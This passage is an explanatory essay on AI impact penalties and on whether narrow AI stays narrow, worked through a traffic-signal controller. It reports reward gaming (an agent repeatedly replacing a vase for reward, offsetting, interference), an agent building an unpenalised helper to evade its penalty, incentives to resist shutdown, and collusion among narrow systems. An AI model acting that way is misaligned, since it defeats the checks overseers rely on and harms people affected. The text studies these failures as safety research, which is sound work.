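| Final λ | Side-effect score | Task reward | Side effects per 10 units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
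| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | none of either |

At a weight of 0.1, the penalty halved the side effects with almost no loss in performance. Higher weights reduced side effects mainly by making the agent do less, and the damage per unit of work rose again. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving. These weights don't correspond to those in the gridworlds, because the 2020 version divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals instead of by the scale.

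Other results make the method look less dependable. On the first task, which appears in both tables, AUP left 28% of the side effects in one set of runs and 52% in the other. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels. The researchers mostly tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every level was new, the version that best kept its task reward cut side effects by only about 22%. Adding more auxiliary goals also made results worse, unlike in the gridworlds. With eight goals, the task reward fell from 30.9 to 0.2, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. So one random goal can protect things that nobody listed, even in a complicated world, but designers have no theory for choosing which goal to use or how many.

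### Letting mistakes set the weight

Researchers still build on AUP. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends it to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world and ranks it above the task. But in all these versions, someone has to choose the weight beforehand.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the system is running. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but in place of auxiliary goals it uses scores from several overseers, which can be small AI models. It adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious fallback action. After every action, the weight changes by the rule

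λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (loss − α)

where the loss is 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 1 if something did, α is the rate of violations that the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α and η both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09, and each step without one lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation, so the weight stays level when one step in ten goes wrong. If violations are more frequent, it rises until they become rarer.

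Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss is at or below the target α in the long run, even if the situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible. The proof assumes that the fallback action never causes a loss and that a high enough weight λ always makes the system choose it. The guarantee is weaker over shorter runs. For a 10% target, if λ starts at 0 and a weight of 1 is enough to force the fallback, the guaranteed limit on average loss is 21% after a hundred steps and 10.1% after ten thousand.

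They tested the rule on two text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the possible actions on one moral concern, such as honesty or fairness. The fallback was the available action with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

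| | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed close to the targets in both games. Designers can also set a target such as "at most one step in ten" much more easily than a weight such as "λ = 0.57", because the target has a plain meaning. In the first game, the researchers could detect no loss of reward from a 15% target, but in the second it reduced reward by about a fifth. Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and counted the violations, so the counts depend on its ability to recognise its own misconduct.

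The rule depends on mistakes, because λ keeps falling until a violation occurs. A city could accept this for a nuisance, such as pedestrians waiting more than two minutes, but not for blocked ambulances. With the nuisance, the controller would soon learn how cautious to be and nobody would come to much harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate of violations and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The method also requires someone to notice each violation soon after it happens, and it requires a fallback that is harmless in every situation, but a signal controller's no-op can sometimes cause harm.

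## How can minimising impact itself do harm?

An impact penalty gives a system a reason to keep the world close to a baseline, and some ways of doing that hurt people. Suppose a city switches on its traffic-signal controller at eight in the morning and uses the traffic at that moment as the baseline. A coach leaving for another city is waiting at a red light on the edge of town. Once the coach has gone, the controller can no longer bring about any state in which the coach is in town, and the relative reachability penalty counts each of those states as a lost option. The controller can prevent this loss by keeping the light red.

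Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds to test for this failure and two others. They tried three baselines: the *starting state*, *inaction* since the start, and *stepwise inaction*, in which the agent skips only its latest action. They combined each baseline with relative reachability, with attainable utility, and with *unreachability*, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline.

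### The sushi, the vase and the box

In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent must walk to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without taking the sushi off the belt on the way. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. The relative reachability and attainable utility agents took it off the belt when their baseline was the starting state, because once the sushi is eaten, fewer options remain than at the start. This is *interference*, in which an agent keeps its measured impact low by blocking a change it did not cause. Either inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

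In the vase test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken under the inaction baseline, so an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. After collecting its points, the agent put the vase back on the belt. This is *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the results of its own action to return to the baseline. Krakovna told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that in the first version of this test the agent kept taking the vase off and putting it back to collect more reward. She changed the layout so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

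A signal controller could treat an ambulance the same way. Suppose it earns 10 points for getting an ambulance off the main road and loses 0.1 for every minute the city differs from the inaction baseline. Without the controller, the ambulance would reach the hospital eight minutes later. If the controller lets it arrive early, everything the hospital does next runs ahead of the baseline, and the controller loses 5 points over the remaining 50 minutes of the shift. If the controller holds the ambulance at the last junction for eight minutes, it loses only 0.8.

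The box test checks whether a measure gives larger irreversible effects a higher penalty. A box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. After either push, the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shortest path. The other two measures give the corner push a higher penalty because it rules out more future states.

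A traffic-signal controller with an unreachability penalty would have this problem from its first green light. Once a few cars drive through and leave town for good, the controller can no longer restore the traffic as it was at eight o'clock. The penalty is then at its maximum, so closing a whole street afterwards would not increase it.

These are the results for the versions in which a state counts as less reachable if it takes longer to reach:

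| Test | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability | fail | pass | pass |
| Sushi | Attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Vase | Unreachability | pass | fail | pass |
| Vase | Relative reachability | pass | fail | pass |
| Vase | Attainable utility | pass | fail or mixed | pass |
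| Box | Unreachability | fail | fail | fail |
| Box | Relative reachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Box | Attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability agent passed the sushi test by accident. It could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so its penalty never changed and had no effect on its behaviour.

Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise inaction baseline. That baseline therefore seemed like the right choice, at least on boards where doing nothing is safe.

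### The no-op on a winding road

Designers who use the stepwise baseline have to account for delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The measure therefore compares a forecast in which the agent takes its action and then does nothing more with one in which it does nothing from the start.

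If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car leaves the road at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a crash is then always the default outcome, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which the crash would have spilled anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly minimising impact can go. The car is at a bend, and if it doesn't steer in this step, it will be too late. Each row shows how well the car could still achieve an auxiliary goal.

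| | No-op (crash) | Steer smoothly | Steer sharply, spilling the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee stays in the cup | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Passengers arrive unhurt | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Car still works | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Impact, counting losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact, counting gains and losses | 0 | 30 | 20 |

If only losses count, all three choices have the same impact. If gains count too, as in AUP, the crash has no impact and smooth steering has the most. AUP then divides by the sum of the no-op column, which is zero here. Even a sum close to zero would make the penalty for steering enormous. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes Yudkowsky waving his hands and making a wordless noise when somebody wrote a penalty with such a denominator on a whiteboard.

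Problems can also arise on a straight road. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), posted under Krakovna's forum username, describes a hypothetical car accelerating towards its destination with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car is moving, a no-op (taking no action) keeps it moving. The agent is penalised when it accelerates, because the forecasts then show the collision, but a large enough reward for arriving could outweigh the penalty. After that, the collision is part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to brake.

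One commenter suggested comparing both outcomes with the current state instead, since hitting somebody changes more than braking does. Turner, who developed AUP, liked this baseline but replied that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that is already running, and could stay on, would count being switched off as a very large change.

Going back to the inaction baseline does not make driving safe either. Lindner and colleagues note that an AI may take over from a human driver when the car is already at speed, so the inaction baseline also includes a crash. Experts could design a safe default policy by hand, but that takes time and is not always feasible. Lindner and colleagues describe finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

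A suitable default is easier to define for a narrow-task system. Krakovna and colleagues suggested "following the road" as a better default than a no-op, but thought it would be hard to define such a default without reference to the task. The maker of a driving system needs a default for only one task. Turner also suggested replacing the no-op, in his case with a policy trained to be deliberately simple. A city can use its old fixed timer as the default for a new signal controller. But the controller is not penalised for harm the timer would also have caused, so if the timer gave pedestrians too little time to cross, the controller can do the same. For a car, even a default of slowing down and stopping can be dangerous, as the robotaxi record shows.

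### Closing a door after opening it

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive for offsetting, including the kind that people want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast shows the vase breaking. One step later, the vase is going to break by default, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty. Under the inaction baseline the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

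A signal controller might turn every light red, including those at pedestrian crossings, to let a fire engine out of its station. If the lights stay red until the next command, the stepwise baseline is now a standstill. The controller is still rewarded for releasing the vehicles it counts, but the penalty gives it no reason to let pedestrians cross again.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects that were only a means to the task, such as an open door, from effects that were the point of the task, such as an unbroken vase. People want an agent to undo the first kind but not the second. A penalty that ignores why an action was useful treats both kinds the same. By the 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline. The 2020 paper proposes using the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for every step on which the task remains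 done. An agent that earns points for as long as the vase is intact would lose them by putting it back.

This makes safety depend partly on the task reward again, and Lindner and his co-authors give three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent accept new side effects. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. Many tasks also have no point of completion. Signal control is one, because vehicles keep arriving.

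Vika's post suggests an alternative for tasks with occasional rewards, restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. That would protect the rescued vase and still encourage the agent to close the door. But a signal controller receives a reward at every step, so its baseline would also restart at every step, making it the same as the stepwise baseline.

Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. If a controller has kept a street quiet for two years, a school may have moved its entrance there. Sending the traffic back would bring the city closer to how it would be without the controller, but it would put children at risk. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent plan over a limited period and compare the result with doing nothing for that period. It could then close a door it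 had just opened, but would have no incentive to undo what it did years ago. The right length for the period is hard to choose, because the comparison leaves out any effect that appears after the period ends.

### Keeping future tasks possible

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also try to justify the approach more firmly, arguing that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things later in the same place. If it breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. Their *future-tasks* method therefore adds a bonus for how well the agent could do an unknown next task, which they model as reaching a randomly chosen state.

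On its own, this bonus leads to interference. A person who eats the sushi makes every future task involving sushi impossible, so the agent takes it away. To prevent this, the method imagines a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. For each possible goal, the bonus is proportional to

γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the real agent would need to reach the goal from its current position, and n′ is the number the reference agent would need. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reference agent needs 20 steps. The real agent gets 0.82 if it needs 20 steps or fewer, and 0.37 if it has made such a mess that it needs 100. If the reference agent could never reach the goal, the bonus for it is zero whatever the real agent does, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

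Krakovna and colleagues also define exactly when the bonus gives the agent an incentive to interfere. It does so if some policy would do better than the baseline policy when the agent receives only the bonus and no task reward. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in a *deterministic* world, where each action has only one possible result. The larger of n and n′ is never smaller than n′, so no policy can earn more than one that matches the reference agent.

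They compared the method with a simple reward for being able to return to the starting state. In this vase test, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the coin tests, boxes block the way to coins that disappear when the agent collects them, so the agent cannot finish without an irreversible action. The numbers are average harmful acts per run:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, 2 boxes | Coins, 3 boxes |
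|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method did everything its designers wanted on boards with fewer than three boxes, but it ran out of memory when there were three. The neural network could handle the three-box board, which is still far smaller than a city, but its agent caused about a third as much damage as an agent with no extra reward.

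In a deterministic world, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the method mostly provides a better justification for an existing measure. The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over a vase, and the method draws the real world and the reference world separately. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it blocks the door, the vase always survives in the real world and the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again gains by interfering. Using the same chance events in both worlds would remove the gain, since the probability would be 0.9 either way. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but nobody can rerun a morning in a city to find out which lorry would have broken down without the controller.

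Schimpf and Fluri add in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the reference world becomes less certain the longer the agent runs, because it is forecast from the start of the run. After a year, estimating what traffic would be like without the controller would mean predicting which routes people would have chosen and what system the city would have bought instead. They also note that relative reachability, AUP and future tasks all require the agent to explore before it can estimate its penalty. It can explore in a simulator, which may differ from the real world, or in the real world before the penalty works properly.

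Researchers have largely solved insensitivity to size on small boards, and they can rule out interference where chance plays no part. But they have not found a baseline that permits only the offsetting people want. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still listed the car in a bend as a problem for the baseline that assumes no further action. Overman and Bayati's 2026 rule doesn't solve that problem either, because the rule needs a harmless fallback.

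### When every action looks drastic

An impact penalty can also make a system useless by discouraging it from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues describe *inaction incentives*, which arise where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. For example, keeping a traffic light green for one more second could let another car through and make a bus behind it miss the next light. Half an hour later, hundreds of vehicles might not be where they would otherwise have been. If impact is measured by tracking each vehicle, even an ordinary green light has a huge impact.

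Suppose extending a green light earns 1 point and has a measured impact of 100, nearly all of it from such reshuffling. Closing a side street earns 1.5 points and has an impact of 105. The rewards are then

extend the green: 1 − 100λ

close the side street: 1.5 − 105λ

Extending the green light scores higher than doing nothing only if the weight λ is below 0.01, but at any such weight closing the street scores higher still. Above about 0.014, the controller does nothing. No weight makes it behave sensibly, because the harmless disturbance masks the harmful one.

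Better prediction can make this worse, since a system that foresees more consequences has more to count. Lindner and his co-authors don't recommend making systems worse at prediction, because a system needs to predict side effects to avoid them. Describing the world more coarsely, by queue lengths instead of individual cars, would help, though some chaotic effects are large enough to show up anyway. They prefer Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working penalty that did this.

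If every available action already has the maximum impact, the penalty no longer favours one over another. In Arbital's example, an AI that disturbs the whole atmosphere with every movement incurs no extra penalty for steering a storm where it wants one. The AI could also build a weather-control system so that its later actions disturb nothing. A traffic controller that manages access roads might similarly keep most cars out of the city, since near-empty streets are easy to hold at the baseline.

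### A helper without a penalty

Stuart Armstrong, Levinstein's co-author, found a way around many impact penalties. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes an agent that builds a second agent to pursue its reward and from then on takes only no-ops, actions that do nothing. The stepwise baseline compares each of the first agent's actions with a no-op, so the difference is zero. The second agent has no penalty of its own and can act without restriction, as long as the first agent can keep taking no-ops.

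The inaction baseline gives better protection if the penalty is based on measurements of the world, such as air pressure and stock prices, because it then counts changes no matter who makes them. Penalties based on the agent's own abilities protect less well. In Naiff and Goel's summary of the results, a rule against losing abilities still works when there is a helper, but a helper can get around a rule against gaining them. A helper can therefore escape AUP's penalty on gains by gaining power on the agent's behalf.

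One reply in the comments on Armstrong's post is that forecasts should reveal the plan. If the measure looks ahead from the moment the agent builds its helper, the forecast will include the helper's actions, and designers can choose auxiliary goals that any active helper would affect. The counter-argument is that the agent incurs this penalty only once. Designers have to set the penalty's weight low enough to permit some useful action, and a skilled helper might affect the auxiliary goals less than that action would. The incentive to build a helper is stronger on a winding road, because the agent may be penalised for every turn of the wheel but only once for a helper that steers.

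A controller that can only leave the lights as they are or switch them can't build anything, so in this case limiting its actions protects people better than penalising its impact. An AI agent that can write and schedule programs already has the means to build something.

Ordinary engineering can produce a related problem without any scheming. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails, and credits Armstrong with noticing the problem. Suppose a city installs a standby signal controller that acts whenever the main one sends no command. If the main controller closes a street, its measured impact is close to zero because the standby would have closed the street anyway. The same is true of the standby, so neither measurement captures the effect of the closure. Engineers could avoid this by defining the baseline as a world with both controllers off,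 but they would have to remember to include the second controller.

### Deciding which changes matter

Even a perfect measure of change would penalise improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste, such as oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. Increasing the penalty's weight eventually shuts the plant down without ever making the AI choose the safe reaction. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. Schimpf and Fluri likewise point out that relative reachability, AUP and future tasks don't distinguish good large effects from bad ones.

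Designers could exempt the consequences they want from the impact measure, but those are hard to separate from the rest. If an AI paints every car pink, it should be acceptable for people to notice, but not for the paint to contain tiny machines that keep copying themselves, even though both are consequences of completing the task. Arbital also describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. To rule this out, the measure has to count longer lives as part of the purpose of a cure, which is a judgement about what people value.

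The impact of a change also depends on whom it affects. Turner (2019) observes in *Deducing Impact* that a traffic jam matters a lot to commuters who are running late and little to everyone else. The future-tasks method cannot directly represent this difference because, according to *Be Considerate* (2021), its bonus depends on the agent's *own* ability to complete future tasks. A traffic signal controller can change its lights just as easily after an ambulance has been stuck for half an hour, so the method might miss most of the harm to the patient.

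Armstrong argued in the comments on Krakovna's post that an impact measure needs some understanding of what things are to distinguish a disaster, such as a pedestrian's death, from something trivial, such as startling a pigeon. Krakovna replied that measures of lost options can distinguish them because a death removes far more possibilities, though she doubted that such measures could work entirely without that understanding. Turner thought impact penalties might prevent an AI from seizing power without it, but that fully avoiding ordinary side effects would require it. For instance, a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet would never affect what the agent can achieve, so a penalty based only on changes in the agent's own abilities would miss it.

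In the AXRP interview, Krakovna accepted that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, but she did not think this made the approach pointless. Designers could learn from people which options deserve more weight, and a separate low-impact term might be easier to inspect than a single reward that mixes everything. She was not certain this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general.

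The list of things that matter may be fairly short for a narrow-task system. Traffic engineers, for example, can name pedestrians, ambulances, buses, noise and access to homes. But once they can measure one of these, they can usually put it directly into the objective or set a hard limit on it, as they do with minimum crossing times. The penalty was meant to protect whatever they forgot, and for those things it relies on only a rough measure of what is important.

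An impact measure can still help decide what people should check. Arbital suggests showing operators a plan's effects in order of size, so that they don't miss a large one, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that a system could ask for feedback when its penalty is high. An engineer who saw that a new timing plan would cut off a side street could quickly judge whether that was acceptable. Like Karnofsky's tool AI, this suits slow decisions such as timing plans better than a controller's choices every five seconds, although the engineer could review the rules the controller follows.

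## Would narrow systems stay narrow once they compete and work together?

A city that has an engineer review every traffic-light timing plan may drop the review when a supplier offers a controller that responds to traffic within seconds. People can remove a narrow system's limits this way, or connect it to other systems, without any technical failure.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents will not survive competition. One reason is economic, since people usually want a result rather than advice about how to get it. A driver using Google Maps, for example, wants to reach the destination and would be glad not to drive.

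A person who checks each step also limits how fast the whole process can run. If the check takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast (Amdahl's law). Suppose software takes an hour to calculate a timing plan and an engineer takes an hour to check it. Making the software a thousand times faster only about halves the total, and the engineer's check takes up nearly all the time that remains. As the software gets faster, a city can therefore save a larger share of the total time by removing the check.

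The person may eventually add errors as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Gwern expects people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the switch to agents, but they don't remove the pressure to make it.

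In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts this for fast decisions, such as steering a vehicle or trading shares, but not for slow, high-stakes ones, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can quickly choose from a short list. In traffic control, software would time each green light and the council would decide whether to close a street. This division seems reasonable, but it would leave most of a signal controller's decisions without human approval.

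Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn, because a system that can choose its own data learns more from each example. Suppose a controller needs to find the shortest green light that clears a typical queue. If it tries lengths at random, it needs roughly a thousand trials to narrow the answer to a thousandth of the possible range. If it tries the middle of the remaining range each time, it needs about ten, because each trial halves the range. But on a real road, every trial that is too short leaves drivers waiting, so the controller affects the world while it learns.

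AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a larger example. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that people had never reached.

Large language models complicate this argument. They get most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything. But their developers then train them to act. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI companies do this because it makes business sense and users want it. These reasons support the economic argument more than the one about learning.

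A tool AI might also recommend becoming an agent. In his post *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else available, so the best plan may be to let the AI do that work. A narrow route planner would not suggest this unless its plans could include new uses of software.

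None of this shows that narrow systems must become general. AlphaGo became a much stronger agent but still only played Go, and a robotaxi acts without approval but only drives. Gwern's argument instead gives reason to doubt that a narrow system's affordances will stay limited. Databases, long-term memory and internet access can all make a system better at its job, so developers have reasons to add them even if the job stays the same.

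### Many services instead of one general agent

Drexler's model gives a reason to expect that AI could do everything people want without any single system becoming a general agent. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah defines a *service* as an AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its output, resources and time. Translating a document and designing a bridge are both services. Building a new service is also a service, so when no existing system can do a task, another system builds one that can. The whole collection could then do any task, although no single system in it could do them all.

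The services can have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is a translation system, which would benefit from knowing history, chemistry and psychology but would still only turn one text into another. He expects that training for speed and quality would keep it to this task, because planning anything else would waste computation. Separate services can also check each other's work, and engineers can test each one and see what information passes between them.

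The case for specialisation rests partly on an analogy with companies, where chemists and accountants learn separately because their knowledge overlaps little. If AI follows the same pattern, developers have little commercial reason to put every ability into one agent.

In *Comments on CAIS*, a reply to Drexler's ideas about comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Richard Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his reply, for instance, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work.

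Shah bases a related objection on the history of the field. In vision and language, systems trained *end-to-end*, from raw input to final output, came to beat systems that engineers had divided into parts. He expects services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expects a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build one.

The Cruise crash shows how dividing a task can lose information. The camera image showed the woman's legs, but the software based its response on the label "side impact", which omitted them. An end-to-end system could in principle have used the image directly. However, the label also allowed investigators to identify the error, whereas with an end-to-end system they might have found only that the car moved.

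Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the collection of services. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its narrow systems into a single system that makes the decisions and pursues an open-ended goal, such as raising the share price. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

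Drexler writes in his report that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. He also warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent. He hopes people will have powerful services before that happens and use them to build strong defences. In the comments on Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asks why there would be time to prepare, since anyone with access to the services could immediately assemble an agent from them. Shah suspects Drexler would reply that such an agent would be little more capable than the services already in use, but Shah disagrees because he thinks unified agents work better.

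### How narrow parts add up

Connecting narrow systems can produce broad abilities without retraining. Suppose a city buys a planning agent to manage large events. The agent can call a forecasting service, the signal controller, a robotaxi fleet's booking system and a program that sends messages to drivers. Each service does one job, but the planner can now predict a crowd, hold back traffic, send cars and tell drivers where to go. Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the joint system's abilities determine its effects. A model's own abilities may expand when developers build it into an agent, or shrink when they add monitoring.

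This weakens the premise that people can test a bounded task thoroughly. With ten services, engineers can run ten separate sets of tests, but there are 1,013 ways to combine two or more services, even ignoring the order of the calls. Ngo is most worried about the planner, which he calls an overseer. The overseer needs a broad understanding of the world to combine services for new tasks, and it may have to run for a long time to carry out complex plans. The most important limits on the services then don't apply to the system that directs them.

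Bengio and colleagues warned that narrow AIs could also collude. Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion among systems that answer questions. Collusion is easiest when a few systems with similar aims interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can instead use many different systems that propose and criticise answers and keep no memory between questions. If each of five critics misses a deceptive answer 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if all five are copies of one general model, they may share its blind spots, and the figure could be close to 20%.

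On the road, the conditions often favour collusion. Two robotaxi companies in one city are few, have similar aims, and can see each other's fares all day. Suppose each earns 10 a day while fares are high. A company that cuts its fares earns 15 for one day, after which its rival follows and both earn 5 from then on. If γ is how much tomorrow's income counts compared with today's, keeping fares high is worth more when

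10 / (1 − γ) > 15 + 5γ / (1 − γ), which means γ > 0.5.

Developers normally set the discount factor γ close to 1 in training, so two pricing programs could settle on high fares by trial and error, without exchanging messages or having an internal representation of anything like a cartel. Whether they would depends on how they learn, but limiting each program to pricing doesn't prevent it.

Systems can also reinforce each other without any gain to either. For example, suppose two parallel roads, A and B, meet at a junction where a traffic-light controller divides each minute of green in proportion to the cars arriving, and a navigation app sends drivers to whichever road is faster. If a road's light is red for r seconds of each minute, a car that arrives at a random moment waits r²/120 seconds on average, ignoring the time the queue takes to clear.

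| Cars per hour, A and B | Seconds of green, A and B | Average wait, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 520 and 480 | 31.2 and 28.8 | 6.9 s and 8.1 s |
| 600 and 400 | 36 and 24 | 4.8 s and 10.8 s |
| 700 and 300 | 42 and 18 | 2.7 s and 14.7 s |

Road A starts with slightly more traffic, so the signal controller gives it slightly more green time and it becomes slightly faster. The navigation app then sends more drivers to A, and the controller gives A even more green time. This continues until congestion on A or a minimum green time on B stops it. Each time A gains green time, people who live on B wait longer. Both systems do what their makers intended, so an engineer who tested either one with the other held fixed would find nothing wrong.

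Researchers have simulated a similar situation, in which driverless cars share roads with human drivers. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) notes that human drivers mostly choose routes from experience, while driverless cars can learn from far more data. *RouteRL* (2025), which describes a framework for simulating this kind of traffic, lists as an open question whether fleets could exploit human drivers.

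*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) used that framework to simulate traffic on the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. Simulated human drivers first repeated their commute until their route choices settled. Some of them then switched to driverless cars, which learned to minimise their own travel times through reinforcement learning. In Ingolstadt, with 40% driverless cars, the remaining human drivers' journeys took 1.7% longer, or about 20 seconds on a 20-minute trip, although nobody had trained the cars to gain at other drivers' expense.

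The researchers then added a social term to each car's reward:

reward = −(own travel time) − β · (delay the car causes others)

To calculate the delay, they reran the day without that car and compared everyone else's travel times. Suppose one route takes a car 10 minutes and delays other drivers by 5 minutes in total, while another takes 12 minutes and delays them by 1. The car takes the first route when β is 0 but the second when β is 1, because the totals are then 15 and 13 minutes.

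With the social term, the increase for other vehicles fell from 1.7% to 1.1%. The driverless cars' journeys were also shorter than under selfish routing, presumably because each car benefited from the social term in the others' routing. But giving the term too much weight slowed the driverless cars and the system as a whole.

The social term is a kind of impact penalty whose baseline is a world without the car. It works here because a simulator can rerun the day without each car, but 400 cars learning over 10,000 simulated days would need four million extra runs. Psarou and colleagues reduced the number of reruns by calculating the term only for the cars whose routes mattered most. The simulated human drivers stop adapting once the driverless cars arrive, so real drivers might avoid some of the delay or create new jams. The term also counts only travel time, so it leaves out other harms,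 such as the noise of robotaxis on a quiet street.

### Do specialists still win?

If specialists reliably did better work, competition would keep AI narrow, but the record is mixed. General language models have taken over much of the work that once needed separate systems, including translation, summarising and programming. Drexler's report describes an early sign of this. Google's researchers trained one translation model on twelve language pairs, with no more parameters than their model for a single pair, and it came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. A company may accept slightly worse results if it can run one model instead of twelve.

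Mateusz argued in early 2025 that general knowledge did not yet mean mastery of every field. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. Those models are long out of date, and a model with uneven abilities can still be general. Mateusz's example of AlphaFold is better evidence, because it shows that a specialized system can be very useful without broad knowledge.

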